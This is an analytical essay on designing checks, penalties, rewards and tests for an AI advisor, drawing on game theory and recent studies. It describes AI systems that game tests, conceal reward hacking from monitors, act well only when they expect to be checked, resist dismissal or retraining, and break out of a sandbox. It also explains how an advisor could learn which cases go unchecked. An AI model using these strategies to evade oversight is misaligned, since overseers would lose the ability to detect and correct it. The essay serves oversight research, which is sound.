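In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The first round of audits showed where people had cheated. According to an earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the rate of evasion was 0.3 percent for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the authority, and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so by these figures people hid about 2 percent of their income overall.

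A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to third-party reports than to moral reluctance to cheat. Matching two reports costs the authority very little, so it can check almost every figure that a third party supplies. For self-reported income, it has to rely on occasional audits. Most of the remaining evasion was where checks were expensive, but the experiment did not vary third-party reporting, so the contrast does not prove that evasion moved from one kind of income to the other.

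People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. Kleven and colleagues infer that being audited raised people's estimate of the chance of detection. The letters also raised reported income, and the increase was larger when they stated a higher probability of an audit. Both results suggest that deterrence depends on how often people expect to be checked, which may differ from how often they are checked. A manager who checks often but never tells her advisor could miss much of the benefit.

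### When the gain from one success is enormous

The threshold G/(G + L) approaches 100 percent when the gain from an undetected violation far exceeds the loss from getting caught. An extreme example is smuggling a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) concludes from a game-theoretic model that the United States would probably have to inspect every container unless it could threaten severe retaliation.

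Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, list the figures behind this result. About 12 million containers arrive, and inspecting one costs about $30. A successful attack would do about $3 trillion of damage, and they assume it would be worth the same amount to the smuggler. An attempt costs the smuggler between $500 million and $1 billion. They assume retaliation would cost the smuggler $2.98 trillion after a successful attack, and either nothing or $50 billion after a failed attempt.

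The table applies the model's formula with an attempt that costs $1 billion and inspections that never miss a weapon.

| Retaliation that the smuggler expects | Smuggler's net gain from success | Smuggler's loss from failure | Share of containers to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,999 billion | $1 billion | 99.97% |
| Only after a successful attack | $19 billion | $1 billion | 95% |
| After a success or a failure | $19 billion | $51 billion | 27% |

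Retaliation after a successful attack removes more than 99 percent of the smuggler's gain, but it hardly reduces the inspection rate needed for deterrence, because a smuggler who fails still loses very little. Adding a much smaller penalty for failed attempts lowers the required rate to 27 percent. If inspections found only half of the weapons, this rate would double to 54 percent. Without the penalty for failed attempts, it would exceed 100 percent with or without retaliation, so inspections could not deter the smuggler.

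These figures also depend on the smuggler believing the threat. Retaliation can harm the country that carries it out, and Shan and Zhuang extend the model to let the country decide afterwards whether to retaliate. The threat is credible if retaliating would harm the country less than breaking its word would, counting any public support it would lose. In their example, if the smuggler doubts that the country would retaliate after a successful attack, the country has to inspect every container.

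A checker may therefore need to commit to punishing as well as to checking. For example, if the manager's advisor is worth more to her than any alternative, even with its errors, the advisor may expect her to keep it whatever she finds.

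## What an AI advisor has to lose when caught

Unlike a human broker, an AI system has no savings or licence to lose, so what counts as L, its loss when caught, depends on what it in effect pursues.

An advisor that wants only to harm the manager has nothing to lose except the chance to harm her again. The prospect of dismissal may make it wait for a better moment, but it will still want to harm her. Checks protect her from this advisor only by correcting its errors and removing it, so penalties don't change her worst-case payoff.

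Another kind of advisor pursues good grades. Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different behaviours and the training makes the more highly rewarded ones more common. A system trained this way may come to pursue the reward itself. It will then recommend a bad setting if that scores better than a good one, even though it does not aim to wreck the manager's machines. For such an advisor, L is a lower grade, which developers can easily impose during training. Once the advisor is at work in the factory, a low grade deters it only if it still expects to be graded.

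A third advisor might have plans that take time, such as steering the factory's purchases towards one supplier over several years. It needs the manager to keep using it, so it has a reason to avoid dismissal.

### An advisor that wants to stay in use

Suppose the advisor gains 1 from each further decision the manager uses it for, and G = 10 from a bad setting she doesn't check. If she dismisses it as soon as she catches it, L is the number of further decisions she would have used it for. She then has to check a share of settings equal to the threshold G/(G + L).

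| Decisions left after this one | Share she must check |
|---|---|
| 990 | 1% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

An advisor that is about to be replaced has as little to lose as one that wants only to do harm. The manager can compensate by checking more often as the replacement date approaches. If she follows the formula over the last 1,000 decisions, she makes only about 47 checks on average, because the high rates apply to so few decisions. She could also keep the date uncertain. If the advisor always expects about 90 more decisions, checking just over 10 percent of settings is enough throughout. But the date is hard to keep uncertain if the developer announces when it will withdraw old models. Or she could offer the advisor something it values at 90 when it leaves, provided no check has failed, so that L never falls below 90.

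None of this helps much against a single large opportunity. If a bad setting for the flood valve is worth 10,000 to the advisor and it has 90 decisions left, the manager has to check the valve more than 99 percent of the time. If she doesn't know which setting controls the valve, she has to check almost every setting. To lower the checking rate to 10 percent, L, the advisor's loss when caught, would have to be 90,000.

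Dismissing the advisor limits the harm even when the threat of dismissal fails to deter it. But the threat is weak if the advisor expects its replacement to pursue the same plan, as another copy of the same model might, because the advisor then loses nothing it cares about.

### Retraining an advisor that cheats

Developers often retrain a misbehaving system instead of withdrawing it. An advisor with long-term plans may lose as much from retraining as from dismissal, because the retrained system may no longer pursue those plans. Retraining can change even a system that doesn't think ahead, since penalties make behaviour less common whether or not the system expects them. It also lets the manager keep an advisor she finds useful. However, a penalty applies only to behaviour that somebody detects, so training may favour bad behaviour that is harder to see.

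*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) works out when this happens. In the model, a system in training receives a series of tasks, some of which can't be solved honestly. It can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task has no solution. A coding system might cheat overtly by rewriting the tests so that its faulty program passes. It might cheat in a concealed way by leaving the tests alone and writing a program that works only for those tests.

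In the main example, completing a task earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task reduces the payoff by 0.05, cheating reduces it by 0.01, and concealing the cheating reduces it by another 0.02. A monitor catches 90 percent of overt cheating and 10 percent of concealed cheating. The table shows the average payoff from each action without any penalty and under three possible responses by the developer.

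| Action | No penalty | Detected cheating earns no reward | No cheating earns a reward | Detected cheating earns no reward, reports earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Correct report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
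| False report, if the developer checks a fifth of reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Without a penalty, overt cheating earns the most on every task. If the developer withholds the reward from detected cheating, honest work earns the most on solvable tasks, so the penalty works there. On unsolvable tasks, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating earns the most. In general, this kind of penalty favours concealed over overt cheating whenever concealment lowers the chance of detection by more than the share of the reward it uses up. Here concealment lowers the chance of detection by 0.8 and uses up 0.02 of the reward.

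The monitor would have to catch more than 97 percent of concealed cheating to make giving up the more attractive option. The figure is so high because a system that cheats undetected gains 0.97, while one that gets caught loses only the 0.03 it spent on cheating. It loses no more than that because the developer just withholds a reward the system could not have earned honestly. With G = 0.97 and L = 0.03, the manager's threshold of G/(G + L) is 97 percent.

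A fine raises L. If the monitor still catches only a tenth of concealed cheating, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. If the monitor also flags 5 percent of honest episodes by mistake, the fine has to be more than 17.4 times the reward, because a system that gives up may be fined too. No fine works if the monitor flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating. The developer can't work out the right fine from the monitor's reports alone, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

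A system may not know whether it can solve a task. In the example, concealed cheating has a higher expected payoff than honest work if the system thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance that it can't solve the task. A system that is often unsure will therefore also cheat on tasks it could have solved.

The penalty appears to work at first, because overt cheating declines while concealed cheating, which starts out rare, takes time to spread. In the example, where 30 percent of tasks are unsolvable, the share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29 percent to 3 percent. By then the system conceals its cheating on every unsolvable task. A second monitor, not used in training, that caught 60 percent of concealed cheating would flag 18 percent of episodes.

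### How well the model fits real training

Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these conditions apply to the training of language models. Some published experiments point in the same direction. In one, Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever a second model, reading its written reasoning, noticed cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI cites the risk of such concealment as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

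Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which rewarded coding models for passing a visible test while withholding other tests. Each run included a penalty based on a detector that looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Of the 119 runs with a low final detector score, 75 produced models that passed the visible test at least 10 percentage points more often than they passed all the tests, so a low score was poor evidence of good work. But models trained with stronger penalties did this less. A gap of more than 30 points appeared in only 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty, compared with 21 of 29 additional runs without a penalty. These runs do not show that penalties increased concealment, and they suggest that a strong penalty can help even when the detector is unreliable.

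An incident in July 2026 fits the prediction that cheating concentrates on tasks that seem impossible. OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed on a shared message board. The agents also disguised some commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined. As Hochberg notes, this does not establish that earlier training had selected for concealment.

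### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

The developer can also lower G instead of raising L. If undetected cheating earns nothing, concealing it is wasted effort. A developer could do this by making the test files impossible to edit and grading programs on tests that the system never sees. Both kinds of cheating in the table then have lower payoffs than giving up, however poor the monitor is. But it is hard to find every flaw that cheating could exploit. Developers tend to repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, so Hochberg warns that repairs, too, may favour cheating that monitors cannot detect.

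The developer can also keep the penalty and pay the system for reporting that a task has no solution. The payment has to exceed 0.87, the value of concealed cheating. If the payment is 1 and the developer checks nothing, the system earns more by calling every task unsolvable than by solving the solvable ones at a cost of 0.05. So the developer checks a random share of the reports and pays nothing for false ones. If the system always knows which tasks it can solve, checking just over 5 percent is enough.

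If the system is unsure whether a task is solvable, checking more of its reports can do harm. When the developer checks 20 percent, an unsure system risks losing the payment for an honest but mistaken report, so it prefers concealed cheating whenever it puts the chance that a task is unsolvable between about 8 and 35 percent. Checking about 14 percent removes this range, but the system then reports every task it thinks has more than an 8 percent chance of being unsolvable, including many it could have solved. The best share to check depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer doesn't know.

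The order in which the reward for reports and the penalty are introduced also matters. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that learned to handle all the tasks together. When the reward began at the same time as the penalty, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating, whereas 98 of 100 ended in honest reports when the reward came first. One likely reason is that most tasks were solvable, so the network learned early that reporting earned less reward than honest work. Concealed cheating was then established on the unsolvable tasks before the network could learn that reports earned the most there.

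### Rewarding the auditor as well as the solver

Hochberg's monitor catches a fixed share of cheating. If the monitor is also being trained, its behaviour depends on rewards too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 theory that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the risk of punishment. In 1974 Becker and George Stigler added that the people who enforce the law also need incentives.

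In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a *solver* answers questions and an *auditor* chooses which answers to audit. Suppose the solver gains 1 from a wrong but persuasive answer and loses 10 if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains 10 for catching a wrong answer, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 2 if the answer was right. As in the inspection game, neither has a stable fixed choice. The solver is indifferent between right and wrong answers when the auditor audits 10 percent of answers, and the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 75 percent of answers are right.

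As before, a higher penalty for the solver leads to fewer audits but not to fewer wrong answers. But if the auditor's reward for a catch rises from 10 to 40, the share of right answers rises to 93 percent, because auditing is now worthwhile even when errors are rarer. A developer who can't set the auditing rate in advance should therefore raise the auditor's reward to get better answers.

Two systems that learn in small steps may never settle at this balance. As the solver improves, auditing is no longer rewarded, so the auditor checks less and wrong answers become rewarding again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a controller that keeps adjusting both systems' rewards to maximize the average value to the developer, who assigns 1 to a right answer that the auditor accepts, 0.5 to an error that the auditor catches, 0.1 to a refusal to answer, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to an error that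 the auditor misses.

The experiment used two copies of a small language model with seven billion parameters, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor either accepted the program or wrote a test that it expected the program to fail. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results on separate problems.

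| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62% |
| Solver alone | 62% |
| Solver and auditor, two kinds of fixed reward | 60% and 61% |
| Solver and auditor, adjusted rewards | 29% |

The solver achieved part of this by declining to answer more often. On 400 problems from a different collection, LiveCodeBench, 57 percent of its responses were wrong programs, compared with 84 percent under one of the fixed rewards. But it solved fewer problems overall, and its total value on the developer's scale was lower than before training. The programs it submitted were more likely to be right, so it had some skill at choosing when to answer. Still, on unfamiliar problems it gave up too much of the best case to avoid errors. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

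When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it learned to decline almost everything. Hochberg's model predicts this result when a developer rewards reports that a task is unsolvable and checks none of them.

### Penalties tied to an imperfect measure

Agarwal and colleagues could tell right programs from wrong ones by running them against reliable tests. But often the person who sets the penalty has only a rough measure of the truth. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) examines what penalties can achieve in that case. In its model, the rules prescribe what a sender should report, but the prescribed report reflects the truth imperfectly.

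Suppose the advisor knows how worn a machine is and wants the manager to believe that the wear is severe. The rules require it to report a sensor reading, whose error it also knows. The manager fines it in proportion to the squared difference between its report and the reading. The advisor's best response is to add a constant exaggeration to the reading. If the manager raises the rate of the fine tenfold, the exaggeration falls to a tenth.

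However, the manager learns no more than before, because she could already predict the exaggeration and subtract it to recover the sensor reading. If the sensor's errors vary as much as the wear, the reading halves her uncertainty, measured as a variance, whatever the size of the fine. The advisor never passes on what it knows about the sensor's errors, because correcting for them would move its report further from the reading and raise the fine.

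The report becomes more informative if the advisor also suffers when the manager forms a false belief. The advisor then corrects for some of the sensor's error, although it exaggerates more. A higher fine for departing from the sensor's reading then does harm, because it pushes the advisor back towards the faulty sensor. Bertomeu and Cheynel suggest that shared ownership or later liability for losses could make a human sender care about misleading the receiver. An AI advisor owns nothing, so a developer would have to produce the same effect through training, which again requires a way to find out the truth in at least some cases.

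### How language models respond to punishment

Several experiments have used games with penalties to test whether accountability keeps language models honest. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents, all running on the same model, play 20 rounds of a cooperation game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent and was then split equally. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each agent earned the most by contributing nothing. Agents could announce their planned contributions. An elected manager saw what each agent actually gave and could spend tokens to punish or reward them.

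In the study, an announcement counted as deceptive if the agent's contribution differed from it by more than a set margin. Every agent learned who had been punished, by how much and why when punishment was visible, but a punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens when punishment was anonymous.

| Model | Deceptive announcements, visible punishment | Deceptive announcements, anonymous punishment |
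|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

In a third version, only the target could see a punishment. Claude's rate was 0.6 percent and Grok's was 2.6 percent, each between its rates in the other two versions, but Gemini's rose to 11.3 percent. Each combination had only five trials, and the study doesn't report how much results varied between trials, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

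The experiment also does not test the threshold G/(G + L). The elected manager saw every contribution in all three versions, so the chance of getting caught stayed the same. The versions differed in how much the agents learned about the punishments. If the effect is real, it may come from the agents' concern about how others see them, from seeing others punished, or from instructions that describe a more watchful group.

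Seyedin and colleagues also report that Grok contributed in 16 percent of cases without a manager and in all cases with one. But only the groups with a manager could communicate. In a separate experiment, communication without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95 percent and Qwen's from zero to 62 percent, within the range of 56 to 76 percent that Qwen reached with a manager. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from communication.

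In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied the chance of getting caught. A model's payoff in their game was 10 for acting honestly, 100 for a successful deception and −100 for a failed one. Compared with honesty, deception could gain 90 or lose 110, so its expected payoff was lower once the chance of getting caught passed 45 percent. They raised this chance from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. At every step, six models each made 50 choices in a row and could see their last ten results.

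The instructions also told the models to expect one of three levels of risk of being caught. Models told to expect almost no risk deceived nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught. Those told to expect near-certain detection hardly ever deceived, even when there was no risk. When the instructions put the risk somewhere between 10 and 60 percent, models deceived less as the actual risk rose. The decline was gradual, and some deception often remained when the actual risk was above 45 percent.

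Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on what an AI system believes about the risk, not on the risk itself. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the instructions supplied those beliefs. A model that ignores a string of failures after being told that failure is rare may just be role-playing as instructed. When the instructions were less restrictive, the actual risk did make a difference.

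In both studies, the losses existed only in the text of the game. Nobody retrained or withdrew a model for losing points. Such games can show that a model understands a stated penalty and how much its response depends on the wording. They can't show what the model would treat as a loss outside the game, or whether it would behave the same way if it had more to gain. Rewards in training are a more direct test because they change the model. Most of the models in these two studies were well behind the best available by late 2026. The best models might play a different role or recognize the game as a test.

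### Promises in return for honesty

If an advisor has little to lose from being caught, the manager can try offering it a reward for revealing its plans. Suppose a misaligned advisor expects its plans to bring it 30 if it keeps them secret, and she offers a reward it values at 50, such as a project of its own. It should accept if it thinks she is more than 60 percent likely to keep her word.

Disclosure could save her a lot of checking. When only the advisor knew which of 1,000 settings controlled the flood valve, she had to check all of them. If the advisor tells her that the setting for machine 612 would flood the plant, she can confirm this with one check. She can reward only the disclosures that a check confirms, so that an advisor gains nothing by inventing faults.

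Even so, an advisor could make errors on purpose to collect the reward for revealing them. It could also confess to a small error and stay silent about the valve. To avoid the first problem, she has to reward the advisor less for revealing an error than for never making it. But if the reward is too small, an advisor with larger plans will ignore it.

An AI advisor may also have good reason to doubt a manager's promise to pay it for revealing its plans. Once she knows the plans, she gains nothing from paying, just as she gains nothing from checking an advisor that has already decided to behave well. An AI system can't take her to court, and it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. Rewards during training avoid this problem because they take effect at once, whether or not the system trusts anyone.

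The models in Seyedin and colleagues' game had little reason to trust each other's promises. They sometimes offered tokens in return for votes, but both sides kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. The voter broke 39 percent of these deals and the manager broke 33 percent.

The manager could make her offer more believable by publishing it and placing the reward with a third party who decides whether the advisor has earned it. She could also build a record of paying. An advisor that never discloses anything can't learn from its own experience whether she pays, just as an agent in Xu and colleagues' model that never deceives can't learn how likely it would be to get caught. The advisor would have to rely on records of what she had paid others, which she could have forged.

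## Advisors that know or guess which cases will be checked

Spot-checks work because the advisor doesn't know which recommendations the manager will check. In the batch of 1,000 settings with stakes of 10, ten random checks kept her worst case at about −10. If the advisor finds out which ten she will check, it can make those ten good and the other 990 bad. Every check passes, so she follows the whole batch. She gains 100 from the good settings, loses 9,900 to the bad ones and pays 10 for the checks, for a total of −9,810.

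Drawing the ten settings at random protects her only while the selection is secret. She can safely announce how many she will check and how she will draw them, as long as the advisor can't predict which ones she will get.

### An imperfect hint

Suppose the manager checks a tenth of the settings and dismisses the advisor at the first error she finds. For each setting, the advisor gets a hint about whether she will check it, and the hint is right 90 percent of the time whether or not she will. The advisor errs only when the hint indicates that she won't check.

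She checks 100 of 1,000 settings. The hint is "no check" for 10 of the 100 checked settings and 810 of the 900 unchecked ones. If the advisor errs only on these 820 settings, the chance that she catches any given error falls from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. On average, the advisor makes 81 undetected errors before she catches one, compared with 9 without the hint.

In general, if she checks with probability q and the hint is right with probability a, the detection rate is

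q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a],

and the expected number of undetected errors before capture is

(1 − q)/q × a/(1 − a).

The first factor is the number without a hint, and the second is the odds that the hint is right.

| How often the hint is right | Detection rate per error | Undetected errors before capture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 10% | 9 |
| 70% | 4.5% | 21 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 81 |
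| 99% | 0.1% | 891 |
| 100% | 0% | No limit |

The advisor gained nothing by waiting for a better moment, because every error had the same one-in-ten chance of being checked. A hint about which cases will be checked helps it by showing it the settings where that chance is lower.

The manager can compensate by checking more. With 10,000 settings and a loss of 100 from each bad one, her best checking rate was 10 percent and her highest expected cost was 2,000. If she keeps that rate when the advisor has the 90 percent hint, errors alone can cost her 8,200. Her best rate is now 30 percent, and her highest expected cost, including checks and errors, is 5,200.

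The hint also weakens deterrence. If an advisor without the hint gains 10 from an undetected error and loses 90 when caught, checking 10 percent of settings is enough to deter it. Once it has the hint, she has to check half of them or raise the loss when caught to 810.

If the hint is perfect, she never catches the advisor, so she never has a reason to reject a batch or dismiss the advisor. Each check then protects at most the setting it examines. For every other setting, she still faces the hard trade-off between following the advisor and ignoring it.

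A hint is worth nothing to an advisor that faces only a single decision, because being caught then has no further consequences.

### Where hints come from

In the best-known case of a product that could detect its test, some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until it was over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists several similar cases, including HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update, which was programmed to take effect only several months later.

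People planned those deceptions, but selection can produce the same result without a plan. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and wanted to keep out those that copied themselves too fast. The researchers measured the copying rate in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

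An advisor can also learn from past audits which cases get checked, and it runs no risk if it behaves well while it watches. Suppose the manager checks about a tenth of the settings but, without meaning to, never checks those for the night shift. If she checked night settings at the usual rate, the chance of 29 in a row going unchecked would be less than 5 percent, so an advisor that sees this happen has good reason to think it can err at night without being caught. A rule such as "check every tenth setting" is even easier to learn, so a secret rule without randomness protects her only for a while.

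If the manager instead decides at random whether to check each setting, independently and with the same probability each time, the advisor can learn only the checking rate from past audits. If she hopes to deter the advisor, she may want it to know that rate anyway.

### Drawing the checks after the advice is fixed

The manager can rule out most hints by randomly choosing which settings to check only after the advisor has submitted them and can no longer change them. Her choice can't leak beforehand because she hasn't made it yet. For a batch, she waits until she has all 1,000 settings and then rolls dice to choose ten. If settings arrive one at a time, she rolls the dice after receiving each one.

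Texas officials followed this order with their dice, and the verifier in an interactive proof does the same. A draw made at the same moment as the advisor's choice, like von Stengel's "roulette wheel", works equally well because neither side can react to the other.

A late draw can still fail if the advisor can predict it. If a computer program generates the random numbers and the advisor knows the program and its starting value, it can work out the result in advance. Preparations can also reveal a check. If the manager has to book a spare machine the day before, an advisor that sees her bookings knows when to behave. She could book the machine every day and use it only when the draw calls for a check, but she would then pay for many bookings she doesn't use. A late draw also doesn't help if the advisor knows that some kinds of settings are less likely to be drawn, for instance because they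 are expensive to check.

### When an adversary controls the order of cases

Sometimes the advisor gives all its advice at the start, and the cases then arrive one by one. The decision-maker can use the first cases to test the advice, but whether this works depends on who decides the order of the cases.

Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues (2024), in *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice*, study this for a problem in which each arrival must be matched immediately. In one of their examples, a conference organiser has ordered one meal per guest. The guests queue up, and each says which meals they will eat. The organiser has to give each guest a meal before hearing from the next, and tries to feed as many people as possible. The advice is a forecast of the guests' preferences, based on what they wrote when they registered.

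Here a rule's consistency (its guarantee when the forecast is right) and its robustness (its guarantee whatever the forecast) are fractions of the largest number of guests the organiser could feed. Larger is better, unlike with the cost ratios in the skiing example.

Choo and colleagues prove that if an adversary chooses the guests and their order, no rule can be both 1-consistent and more than 1/2-robust. The proof compares two possible crowds. With 100 guests and 100 meals, for example, the first guest in both crowds will eat meal 1 or 51, the second will eat meal 2 or 52, and so on up to the 50th, who will eat meal 50 or 100. The crowds differ only in the last 50 guests, each of whom will eat only one particular meal, which is from 1 to 50 in crowd A and from 51 to 100 in crowd B.

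Everyone in crowd A gets lunch if the first 50 guests take meals 51 to 100, and everyone in crowd B does if the first 50 take meals 1 to 50. But the organiser can't tell the crowds apart until the 51st guest arrives. If the forecast is crowd A, a 1-consistent rule must give the first 50 guests meals 51 to 100. If crowd B then turns up, the remaining guests won't eat any of the meals left, so half the crowd goes hungry. A more detailed forecast wouldn't help, because the organiser only needs to know which crowd is coming.

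Suppose the organiser trusts the forecast a little less, and the rule only has to feed at least 90 guests when the forecast of crowd A is right. At least 40 of the first 50 guests must then get meals numbered 51 to 100. If crowd B turns up, at most 10 of the meals its last 50 guests want are left, so the rule feeds at most 60 people. In general, a rule that is (1 − α)-consistent is at most (1/2 + α)-robust, for any α from 0 to 1/2. The same limit applies to rules that choose meals at random, because the argument also holds for the average number of guests fed.

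Each percentage point of extra protection therefore lowers the best case by at least one point, the same rate as for Fudenberg and Liang's designer with unrestricted inputs. In the worst case, trusting the forecast completely is also worse than having no forecast, because a well-known randomised method that uses no advice feeds at least 63 percent of the possible number on average.

Choo, Jin and Shin (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching*, prove a tighter limit, using two adversaries that behave identically until half the guests have arrived. They also show that the organiser can do better than tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the forecast. If guests can share meals, their formulas allow a rule that feeds 57 percent in the worst case and 84 percent when the forecast is right, compared with 79 percent for a coin toss with the same worst case.

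### When the order is random

The trade-off almost disappears if the same guests queue in random order. The first few are then a random sample of the whole crowd, so the organiser can use them to test the forecast. Choo and colleagues (2024) call this procedure TestAndMatch.

It first works out the best plan for the predicted crowd. If that plan would feed no more than 69.6 percent of the guests, it ignores the forecast and uses a method that doesn't need one. That percentage is the best guarantee known for such a method when guests arrive in random order.

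Otherwise it follows the plan for a short first stretch. Each guest gets a meal that the plan reserved for somebody with the same preferences, or nothing if no such meal is left. Meanwhile the procedure estimates the L₁ distance between the actual and predicted mix of preferences, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each guest type's actual and predicted shares. Half of this distance is the share of guests the forecast missed, and each of them reduces the number of matches by at most one. If the plan would feed everybody and the forecast missed 10 percent of the guests, the plan still feeds at least 90 percent.

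At the end of the stretch, the procedure compares the estimated share of unforeseen guests with a threshold. For a plan that would feed everybody, the threshold is about 30 percent minus a margin for error in the estimate. The procedure keeps following the plan if the estimate is below the threshold. Otherwise it switches to the method without advice for the rest of the queue.

If the forecast is right, this feeds as many guests as possible. If it is badly wrong, the organiser loses out only during the test, which takes up a shrinking share of the queue as the number of guests grows. The guarantee therefore approaches 69.6 percent, apart from a small chance that the test gives the wrong answer.

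Burathep, Erlebach and Moses (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Matching in the Random Arrival Order Model*, point out a gap in the proof, which relies on the unstated assumption that a perfect plan could feed every guest. If only 60 percent can be fed, TestAndMatch ignores even a forecast that is exactly right. Their corrected version uses any forecast whose plan would feed at least some fixed share of the guests, however small. It also tolerates fewer unforeseen guests, about 18 percent instead of 30 for a plan that would feed everybody. With these changes, the best case again approaches the optimum and the worst case approaches 69.6 percent.

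These guarantees apply to very long queues. The test needs a sample nearly as large as the number of types of guest, so in a short queue with varied preferences, TestAndMatch never uses the forecast. Choo and colleagues suggest shortening the test by grouping similar types.

A short test at the start failed for the manager because her advisor could behave well until the test ended. The organiser's forecaster can't do this because the whole forecast is fixed before the queue forms. If the queue is in random order, checking the first guests amounts to choosing the checks at random after the advice is fixed. But an adversary who arranges the queue can put the guests who would expose a bad forecast at the end.

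### Tests that look like real use

If a single bad setting could flood the plant, the manager may want to test the advisor on simulated machines before she uses any of its advice. She can't keep these tests secret by choosing them after the advisor answers, since she has to decide whether a case is simulated before the advisor sees it.

Kovařík and colleagues show how misleading test results can be if an AI system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one errs in 1 percent of cases, whether in tests or in use. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned system can recognise tests and behave well in them, passing 1,000 tests does not change the odds.

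Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse what happens when an AI system can't tell a test from real use and can't remember earlier tests. Game theorists call this forgetting *imperfect recall*. It would be hard to make a person forget earlier tests, but a developer can get the same effect with an AI system by running many copies from the same saved state.

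In the model, a test affects the advisor's payoff only through the manager's decision whether to use the advisor. In real use, a misaligned advisor gains R from a bad setting and loses 1 from a good one. It gets 0 if the manager never uses it. Tests and real use look the same to the advisor, so it has to give a good setting with the same probability y each time.

Suppose she uses the advisor only if it passes all N tests. A misaligned advisor's expected payoff is then

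y^N [R − (R + 1)y],

which is highest when y = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]. This is the calculation that the advisor made for a batch of settings, with tests in place of spot-checks. If R is 1 and there are ten tests, the advisor gives a good setting 45 percent of the time and passes all ten only about four times in ten thousand. If it always behaved well it would pass, but it would then behave well in real use too, which it dislikes more than not being used. Chen and colleagues call this effect *screening*.

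An advisor with more to gain will behave well more often. If R is 9, it is willing to give good settings up to 90 percent of the time. With the original stakes, where a good setting gains 10 and a bad one loses 40, such an advisor is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 per setting, so the manager can do better by using it than by screening it out. She runs many tests and sets the pass mark just below 90 percent. The advisor aims slightly above the mark and, since it can't tell when the tests are over, behaves equally well in real use. This *disciplining* effect is worth having only if R/(R + 1) is greater than h/(g + h), which is 80 percent here.

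Disciplining the advisor requires the manager to commit in advance to acting on the test results. If she can change her mind and the advisor is worth using even when misaligned, she will use it whatever the results, so it has no reason to behave well. Screening works without commitment, because she doesn't want to use an advisor that has failed a test and would do more harm than good.

Even if an advisor remembers its tests, a manager can keep it uncertain about whether the next case is a test by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose she picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and uses the advisor after that many clean tests. A misaligned advisor does best to err at once, and its first case is a test 99 times in 100. But once in 100 times she has to use an advisor she has never tested. If she thinks it is probably misaligned, she will want to test it first, and an advisor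 that expects this will wait to err. Chen and colleagues prove that unless the advisor forgets its tests or the manager can commit to her plan, tests are useless to her in equilibrium.

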